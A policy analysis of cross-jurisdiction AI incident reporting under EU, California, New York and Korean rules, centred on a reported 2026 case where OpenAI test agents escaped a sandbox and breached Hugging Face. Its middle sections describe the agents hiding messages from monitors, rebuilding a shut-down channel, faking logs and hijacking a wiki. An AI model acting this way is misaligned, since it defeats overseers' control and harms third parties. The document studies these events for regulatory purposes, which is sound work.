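Article 32 of the Korean Act sets no deadline for submitting results. In January 2026, Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reported that forthcoming rules and guidelines were expected to add detail. It is therefore impossible to say, even provisionally, whether Seoul would receive a finding before or after other governments.

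If a company discovers something after launch, the Code gives it a reasonable time to update the Model Report, then five business days to send the update after confirming it. Regardless of any discovery, a signatory must send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, which here would mean by 12 October. A company that was slow to recognise the significance of a test could therefore leave the AI Office with the April report for half a year.

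### What the forms contain

Governments notified on the same day can still receive different information. Cal OES must provide a reporting mechanism that covers four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the company's internal use of the model. New York adopted the same short format.

The European Commission published a longer template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields follow the Code's commitment on incident reporting. That commitment lists nine kinds of information, seven of which belong in the first report. The root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved, can come later, as can any related patterns, such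 as near misses.

South Korea's draft splits the information across three reports. The last would give the cause, the scale of the damage, the follow-up measures (including removal of any remaining risk) and a plan to prevent recurrence.

| What an official wants to know | European Union | California and New York | South Korea (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Start and end dates, or best estimates | Date | Occurrence, in the first report |
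| Which model | The model, with the evidence of its involvement | No separate item, apart from whether internal use was involved | Not among the items listed for the last report |
| How bad it was | The harm and who suffered it | The reasons the incident qualifies | Scale of the damage |
| Why it happened | Chain of events at first, root cause later | Whatever the short statement includes | Cause, in the last report |
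| What the company did | Its response, and what it recommends that authorities do | Whatever the short statement includes | Follow-up measures and a plan against recurrence |
| What is still unknown | The company must record gaps | No separate item | Not among the items listed for the last report |

An official in Sacramento who received only the four required items about the altered weights could infer from the filing itself that the model had passed 10^26 operations and that somebody had died or suffered bodily injury, because the law's definitions require both. But the official could not tell from those items whether one worker had broken an arm or forty had died, whether the model was still on sale, or whether the company had closed the hole that let the intruder in. A helpful company would include these details in its statement, though a statement without them could still meet the requirement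 to be "short and plain".

New York would receive the same items up to twelve days earlier, with less supporting information. The New York office has help interpreting them. In *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화*, 김 (2026) reported that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with the office to evaluate advanced AI systems and review companies' safety frameworks. The centre's staff could compare an incident with what the company had promised to do about that kind of risk, but they would still lack any facts the company had not sent.

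The AI Office would be better placed to assess the model itself, since it should already have the Model Report and could check whether the company had foreseen the problem. But it could not infer an injury just because the company had filed, and would depend on what the company wrote in the field for harm. A filing also would not establish that the model had passed 10^26 operations, as it would in California.

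Officials in Seoul would know little after the first day, perhaps only that an incident had happened. By 18 March they would have the report that deals most directly with the remedy, including a plan to prevent a recurrence, which neither American state requires. But its findings might still change. BSA argued that 15 days is too short to establish a cause, measure the damage, remove the remaining risk and plan prevention, and asked for a final report "as soon as practicable" instead. A company facing a fixed date might submit its best theory of the cause and learn in April that it was wrong.

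The Korean submission on capability findings would be a different kind of document. Baker Botts, describing an earlier draft package, wrote that non-binding guidelines turn the duties into methods, checklists, examples and forms. A completed checklist would show MSIT that the company had assessed offensive hacking, but not necessarily how many practice networks the model had broken into or how much computing time it had needed.

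### Why the accounts come apart

The reports differ partly because the governments ask about different things. The EU's Model Report covers a model about to go on the market with its safeguards in place, while the American summaries cover internal use, where a company's engineers might run a version without the filter that refuses hacking requests. The company could truthfully tell EU officials that the remaining risk from its product was acceptable and tell California officials that the version on its own network was dangerous. Officials who didn't notice that the two documents concerned different versions would think the company had contradicted itself.

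The company may also have seen only part of the incident. If a customer has retrained the model, the customer may have the logs. Under Hochul's memo, a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its knowledge. BSA complained that South Korea's draft doesn't make clear which company in the chain has to report. A Korean customer might therefore give MSIT one account while the developer gave Cal OES another, each from its own records.

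Trade secrets and security cause further differences, though mainly in public documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's rules on redacting published documents resemble California's, and that developers must keep the unredacted information for five years. A regulator that knew to ask could request the missing passage during that time. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report unless national security law requires redactions. The AI Office could therefore read test results that a state official would find blacked out in the public version, but an American company might have to withhold part of a finding about cyber weapons from the AI Office.

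Translation also introduces errors. In its Korean comments, BSA translated the "critical" in California's "critical safety incident" as 치명적, which can mean "fatal", and used 중대, "serious", for the EU's term. 김 used 중대한, a form of the same word, for the incidents that New York's law covers, although New York took its definition from California. A Korean official who read both might well group New York with the EU rather than California.

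BSA's comments contain a more substantial error. They say California's category on model weights includes property damage, but the law limits it to death or bodily injury. An official who relied on that summary could expect California to have received a report of a theft that cost a company millions but injured no one, and could draw a mistaken conclusion from the lack of one.

Lawyers will also shorten reports where they can, because a report might help someone suing the company, and a sentence written in the first days may look careless weeks later. To lower that risk, the Commission's template states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Neither measure makes a detailed account as safe for the company as a brief one. BSA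 is concerned that if South Korea requires companies to report every risk that comes about, they may assess fewer risks. The group represents companies that would bear the duty, so it has an interest in a narrower one, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

### Why the accounts hold together

The company would normally conduct one investigation, with one set of server logs and one timeline. The easiest way to prepare four reports is to complete the longest form and cut it down for the others. Inventing a separate story for each government would take more work, and a court could compare the four reports.

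Penalties for false statements add pressure in the same direction, but they have gaps. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, or about how the developer manages that risk. New York has a similar ban. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Korea's Act fines a company for disobeying an order to correct a violation, so a misleading report there might bring no fine until MSIT had found the problem and ordered a correction.

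California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may not cover everything in an incident report. A misleading sentence about a broken arm, for example, might not count. The ban also exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. That protection is sensible, since few companies would report early if every early mistake were punishable. But California lets the company decide whether to amend its report, even when an honest mistake turns out to matter.

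Officials in different governments may also compare the reports they receive, so the date a company files with one could count against it with another. If it told MSIT on 2 March that it was aware of an incident, it would struggle to persuade New York that it had no reasonable belief in one until 11 March. One early report can thus set the date from which the other deadlines run, and South Korea's short deadline, if MSIT adopts it, could speed up reports to other governments. The same pressure might instead lead a cautious company to delay calling anything an incident.

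### Which differences matter

Two reports can seem to disagree without misleading anyone. In the example, the company discovers the breach at 09:00 on Monday 1 March in San Francisco, which is 02:00 on Tuesday 2 March in Seoul. If each report used local time, the one to Cal OES would give the discovery date as 1 March and the one to MSIT would give it as 2 March. An official with both reports might briefly wonder which date was right, but would realize the time zones explained the difference and would do nothing differently. Rounded figures and shorter descriptions are usually harmless for the same reason.

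A difference between two reports is dangerous when an official who has read only one would act differently after reading the other, and nothing in the first shows that it is out of date. Suppose the company tells New York on 4 March that the intruder altered the weights, that engineers have restored them, and that there is no sign that anyone copied the model. This is all true as far as the company knows. On 15 March its investigators find that the intruder did copy the weights, and the company includes this in its report to California on 16 March and its last report to South Korea on 18 March.

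Officials in Seoul would conclude that somebody has a powerful model and can remove its safeguards, and they might warn Korean banks and hospitals to expect attacks. Officials in Albany might close the file because their report described a problem that the company had fixed. Brussels would have received the reassuring version on 6 March and might not get the correction until 3 April, when the first four-weekly update was due. Albany might never get it, even though the company would have made no false statements to anyone.

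## Who was told when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left the company's test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had built the test to measure how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally make them refuse. Nobody had told the models to attack a real company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

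The incident falls between two of the earlier hypothetical events, the escape and the hospital deaths. Unlike the escape, it had a victim, but nobody was physically harmed. The state definitions barely cover such an event, and lawyers disagree about whether the European one does. The incident is therefore a good test of what governments learn when the law doesn't clearly require a company to report.

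### Who heard in July and August

Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It reported the break-in to law enforcement, and on 16 July it told the public that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after that disclosure, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

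On 31 July, a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If the official was right, and OpenAI knew nothing before 16 July, the Commission learned of OpenAI's role in the five days before the public announcement. The official didn't say whether that first contact was a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September, says that OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office.

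It is less clear whom OpenAI told in the United States. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED did not name any of them. They could include a federal agency, Cal OES, the AI Office or all three.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on the attack that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His remark doesn't establish whether OpenAI contacted the agency anyway.

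Coverage by KQED, The Record and Mission Local mentions no notice to the governments of New York, South Korea or the United Kingdom. OpenAI may still have notified them, since a company can brief a government without saying so in public. Neither New York nor South Korea had an incident-reporting deadline in force at the time.

In Britain, data protection law might have required a report regardless of the AI rules. HSF Kramer explains that a personal data breach is reportable in the UK and the EU even when the attacker is a machine. That duty would normally fall first on the company holding the data, in this case Hugging Face. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and in July was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected.

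| Date (2026) | Who learned | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 16 July | Hugging Face | An intruder was in its systems | Its own security team |
| By 16 July | Law enforcement | A break-in by an unknown attacker | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | The public | An AI agent had carried out the attack | Hugging Face |
| 16 July or soon after | OpenAI | Hugging Face had suffered a breach, which OpenAI then traced to its own test | Hugging Face's disclosure |
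| Probably 16 to 21 July | European Commission | OpenAI's models were involved | OpenAI |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were involved | OpenAI |
| By late July | Law enforcement and other authorities, unnamed | Not specified | OpenAI |
| By 10 August | Cal OES | Enough to judge the event below the SB 53 threshold | Not stated |
| No date | New York, Seoul, London | No record of a notice in the coverage cited above | – |

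The row for OpenAI is less certain than it looks. OpenAI may well have learned of the Hugging Face break-in on 16 July, but its staff knew much earlier that something was wrong. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, two OpenAI employees described how copies of the models had been using an internal system as a shared message board. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, recounts their talk. Before the break-in, OpenAI's monitoring missed the board for about two months, staff then found it and shut it down, and a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

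OpenAI therefore had a capability finding, and arguably a near miss, before the incident. Its models could coordinate to get around controls, and had done so again after a repair. None of the incident rules clearly required the company to tell a government at that stage. A warning then would have helped Hugging Face more than anything it received after 16 July.

It is still unclear how much OpenAI understood at the time. It let two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and they published their findings in late August. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report would give an official little help in determining when OpenAI "discovered" the incident,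 which starts California's 15-day reporting period.

In their early public accounts, OpenAI and Hugging Face also disagreed about how the models got into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not say what data the models had reached or how long they had been inside. By 28 July, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, listed four other platforms that the models had breached. If OpenAI's first notice to Brussels dealt only with Hugging Face, it was incomplete within days.

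### Did the state laws cover it?

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) published *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, which tests the break-in against each part of the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. They write that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically, so the same answer should apply in all three states.

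Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so they don't apply. The fourth, deception, applies only if an event meets several conditions.

Arnold and Llerena think the models may have used deceptive techniques against their developer. The models got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But one could also say that they simply used every means available to solve the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did.

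The METR and Redwood report supplied some of the missing evidence a month later. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Falsifying a log is about as clear a case of subverting a developer's monitoring as the statute could cover. But Küsters, drawing on the Black Hat talk, writes that concealment was not the main reason OpenAI missed the activity. The models apparently recognised in some of their written reasoning that what they were doing was illegitimate, but staff had no practical way to find those passages among millions of others. The faked logs should still count, though, because the statute doesn't require the deception to have worked.

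One condition in SB 53 is that the behaviour happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment but, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. They conclude that the condition is arguably met.

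*Did the manner of the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?* They think the case is weakest here. The break-in cost little money and injured nobody, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They accept that autonomous hacking makes worse outcomes possible, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a condition that every improvement met would rule nothing out.

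The later evidence helps here too, though less. It shows hundreds of agents cooperating against an outside company after their developer had already broken up the cooperation once, which is more alarming than the single runaway agent many readers imagined in July. A lawyer could argue that this demonstrates a raised risk of the model evading its developer's control, one of the routes to catastrophe named in the statute. Someone would still have to judge whether the increase is "material".

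Snow gave his answer on 10 August, more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published. If SB 53 did require a report, and OpenAI's 15 days began by 21 July, the deadline was 5 August at the latest. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but neither statement, as Mission Local quotes it, identifies which reporting condition the incident did not meet. If the agency's reason was that nobody had shown deception, the faked logs were a reason to reconsider.

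Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that a company has to establish deception and increased risk before it owes a report, but officials would need a report, and probably an investigation, to establish either. They would prefer the duty to depend on whether information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of a risk, with the narrow categories kept for more demanding disclosures.

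California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the break-in. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can test Wiener's claim.

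### Did the EU law cover it?

OpenAI told the Commission, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. Küsters thinks it probably fell outside the reporting rules. He cites the exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, and notes that Article 55 places its duties on providers of models already on the market. The model he treats as responsible was unreleased, and the test was internal.

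Whether the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in depends largely on which model a lawyer treats as the cause. OpenAI's agents ran on more than one model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a small-business association, argues in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that because Sol was available in Europe, its provider had duties under the Act to secure it and to report serious incidents. But OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. If Sol's part in the attack is what made it reportable, the duty depended on which models OpenAI used in its test, and the same break-in by the unreleased model alone might have required no report.

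The Commission has suggested a wider reading, telling MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. This reading has some support, since a pre-launch test that ends inside someone else's servers could fail both conditions in the Act's recital on internal use. But Article 2(8) exempts testing, and if the Commission decides case by case, a developer planning an evaluation can't tell in advance whether it would have to report an escape.

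Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's answer did not give companies legal certainty. He said the Act needs updating if the exemption is broad enough to cover a model that breaks out and acts in the world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that nobody should read the Act as leaving a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the outside world.

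Even if the Act did apply, the break-in would have to cause one of the harms in the definition of a serious incident. Hugging Face lost control of some credentials and internal data but found no tampering with its public models, so "serious harm to property" is arguable at best. OpenAI also had reason to report because it has signed the whole Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI realised on 16 July that its models were involved, the five days would have ended on 21 July, the day it went public. The Commission says OpenAI had already been in touch by then.

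The notice doesn't settle the legal argument, since a company can report out of caution and still believe it had no duty to. Küsters wrote in August that there was no clear channel for reporting an incident of this kind to the AI Office. OpenAI reached the Commission anyway, but another company could decline to report and cite his reading in its defence. He suggests that the Commission explain, in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how developers should report serious incidents during pre-market tests.

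### The incidents that followed

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had told them beforehand. Meta disclosed a similar incident around the same time. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's or Meta's cases either.

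In September, outside researchers revealed two more OpenAI cases before the company did. In one, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another over two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks before saying anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

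Reports conflict on whether OpenAI formally told the AI Office about the wiki. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it but would not say when. Euractiv says that OpenAI did not report the incident. A late filing can't easily explain the difference, because The Next Web's article came first. It describes OpenAI's disclosure framework, published on 16 September, as still to come, and Euractiv's article appeared on 18 September.

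The Commission's quoted words don't resolve the conflict. Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company plans to do. He added, "Beyond the incident report, we remain in close contact with OpenAI." Neither sentence mentions the wiki. Euractiv's statement that OpenAI did *not* report links to an earlier Euractiv story with the "tick-box" remark in its headline, so both outlets may have been working from the same comments. Somebody may have taken "the incident report" to be about the wiki when it meant the one about Hugging Face, but that is a guess.

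The other case concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers published an account saying that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attacks. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

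Euractiv's article says the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be, though its headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules. If OpenAI's description is accurate, none of the listed harms occurred and it probably did not have to report the incident, but its duty to report is at least debatable if the researchers are right. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which would be consistent with OpenAI reporting its worst known case but not this one.

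| Incident | Who made it public | AI Office | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI reported it | Below the threshold, according to Cal OES |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Anthropic | Anthropic informed the Commission first; the form is unclear | Not covered, according to Mission Local |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict | Not covered, according to Mission Local |
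| RubyGems | Outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September | No known injury, so only the deception category could apply |

In the first two rows, the companies announced their own part and the Commission had advance notice of it. In the last two, researchers forced the disclosure, and the Commission either got no report or won't say when it got one. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an official in Brussels who had been pleased with OpenAI's openness in July had reason by September to wonder what else had not been disclosed.

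### What the AI Office asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests followed the summer's hacking incidents, but most recipients had disclosed no incident. With so many recipients, the requests seem more like an inspection of the whole industry than an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

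The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents themselves around 9 October, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, then spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

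The Commission's questions suggest that the first notices had conveyed little. About three months after receiving the earliest known notice to any government of OpenAI's role, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists these questions.

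Both companies replied. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, citing a Bloomberg report that they could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would let the Commission pursue the companies without proving that either had missed a reporting deadline. But the theory runs into the same testing exemption, and lawyers had already questioned it in October.

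The US federal government also had to ask for information. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 17 October, in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had subpoenaed both companies for records on AI safety incidents. Members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI over the summer but got little, according to Mission Local.

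### What OpenAI changed

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident in September, it said the industry was overdue for common standards on reporting such events and promised a framework within weeks. On 16 September, it announced an internal framework meant to speed up its reporting of "misalignment", its term for models taking actions that nobody intended, and disclosed further cases in the same post. Euractiv's account doesn't give the framework's target times.

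Unlike a confidential filing, a public disclosure lets officials in Albany, Seoul and London read about an incident on the same day as officials in Brussels. It also suits events like the wiki takeover, where a model misbehaved but nobody could point to any damage, so no law's reporting deadline clearly applied. But OpenAI wrote the framework and can rewrite it, and the framework can't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed, such as the wiki takeover, which OpenAI's own monitoring failed to catch.

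On 21 August, OpenAI also publicly asked California to toughen SB 53, eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI's request as the first such call from a major AI laboratory. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

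The proposal would extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined those incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. With the word "could", conduct would count even if it caused no injury or mass damage, and the Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. Anthropic's three intrusions probably would too, if the models reached anything confidential.

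The wiki incident would be harder to fit within the amendment's wording, because the agents used an abandoned public site and The Next Web reports that they stole nothing. Whether the RubyGems incident counted would depend on whose account was right. OpenAI says the agents collected public information, which would fall outside the wording, but the researchers' version might fall inside it. The message board that OpenAI's staff found before the Hugging Face attack would probably not count, since it involved OpenAI's own systems and no third party. So under the amendment, California would have learned of the July incident, but perhaps not of the earlier warning signs.

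California's legislative session had only days left when OpenAI requested the changes. Politico reported at the time that it was unclear whether they could pass, and neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson responded to its questions. OpenAI's proposed wording may not have become law.

### How uneven the governments' knowledge was

Other governments could learn of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in soon after the Commission did, because it became public at most five days later. After 21 July, officials in Seoul or Sacramento could read the essentials in OpenAI's own post. By late August, they could all read the METR and Redwood report, which probably contained more than any first incident filing would have.

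The governments differed more in what they could do next. The Commission had a notice to follow up and, from 2 August, powers to enforce the Act. Cal OES had decided that OpenAI owed it nothing, so any further questions from California had to come from the attorney general. If OpenAI's public account left out something important, the Commission had the best chance of finding out, but it was still sorting through the replies in December.

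Publicity also can't be relied on to inform the governments that a developer hasn't told. It did in July because Hugging Face caught the intruder and published its findings. But the wiki takeover went on for two months in the spring, and the public heard nothing about it until September. If OpenAI did file a report on it before then, the Commission could have known for weeks or months while the other governments did not. The Commission has refused to give the filing date, so this can't be checked.

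New York's law will not change much for a case like this one. Its duties begin in January, but it copies California's definition, so Arnold and Llerena's doubts about that definition will apply equally in New York. If another developer's models broke into a company like Hugging Face in February, the developer's lawyers could look at what Cal OES said in August and advise that no report to New York was due.

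## Who was told when the news was a capability and not an incident?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The announcement was about a capability rather than harm the model had caused, so none of the incident rules clearly applied. Some governments still heard about the capability before the public did, and a few had the model months before others. In June, the US government used export-control law to bar foreigners from the next version.

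A company that finds a dangerous capability in its model can tell a government about it, perhaps by phone. It can also share evidence, such as test scores or a list of the flaws the model has found, or provide the model so that officials can test it themselves. Officials who have only been told about the capability can advise people to update their software, but if they have the model, they can use it to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks.

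### Before and after the announcement

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before the model was made public. Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026) names two of the agencies briefed: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend federal networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time over an attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, so good relations can't explain why officials were told early.

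Germany also had some warning. *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model* (Haeck and Clark, 2026) reports that the German cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was in touch with Anthropic about the model a few weeks before the announcement. The BSI's head said that conversations with the developers had given the agency "meaningful insight" into how the model worked, but the agency had not tested it.

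Anthropic announced the capability publicly on 7 April. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave 12 named technology companies, all American, and about 40 unnamed organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. It did not put the model on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. Any government could therefore read the announcement and much of the evidence that day.

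Haeck and Clark asked eight national cyber agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic, and only Germany's BSI reported any. A spokesperson for the Dutch agency said it was hard to verify the real impact of the flaws "without technical details". The Dutch needed a list of the flaws more than the model's success rates. A model card can include those rates, but it can't safely list unrepaired flaws in software that millions of people use.

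The European Commission's position was less clear. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said in April that the Commission had "received certain information" from Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. Laura Caroli, who advised on the drafting of the AI Act, told Haeck and Clark that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. Regnier pointed instead to the Code of Practice, under which a signatory must assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". Both positions can be right, because Anthropic may have had to assess the risks without yet owing the AI Office a Model Report.

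California was in a similar position. If Mythos Preview was above the state's computing threshold, Cal OES could have learned of the model's abilities from a confidential summary of internal use.

Even within the US government, the details took time to spread. Anthropic briefed federal agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). CISA may have known in March or early April what the chief information officers were told in May.

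### What the British and Americans measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access to the model early enough to publish its own results on 13 April. On 10 April, Britain's AI minister said the government had already "taken action on our findings". The institute probably had the model before 7 April, since the tests and any action that followed would have taken time, but the minister gave no date.

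AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

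AISI also explained why these scores might overstate the danger. The practice network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A finance ministry deciding whether to alarm its banks would want to know this, and an official who had heard only the headline would not.

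The April results were soon out of date. On 13 May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each time, some of that rise could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

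The US government learned something more specific. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to the general who heads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that a US official later confirmed a narrower claim, that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, which does not mean it broke into them. The NSA declined to comment. Even on the narrower account, the US government knew of specific flaws in its own most sensitive networks, which it could not have learned from a model card.

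### Japan and South Korea

Japan got the model through an arrangement between finance ministries. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* reports that on 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and companies would have access within about two weeks. Three weeks later, on 2 June, Katayama announced that the government and some banks could now use Mythos Preview, and thanked the US Treasury for keeping its commitment. In the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she describes Anthropic as private "at least in principle", but adds that the US government has taken the lead.

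Japan had already been using evidence from AISI, the British institute. On 29 May, Katayama said it mattered that Japan had obtained a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because AISI had recognised it as passing a certain threshold (Japan's Financial Services Agency, 2026). Japan did not need a private report from either company to know this, because AISI publishes its results.

South Korea first acted with only the public announcement to go on. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic published, MSIT asked about 30,000 companies to check their security, Digital Today reported, and on 30 April the ministry sent further guidance. The day before, a member of the National Assembly complained that Britain had access to the model and Korea did not, according to Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*.

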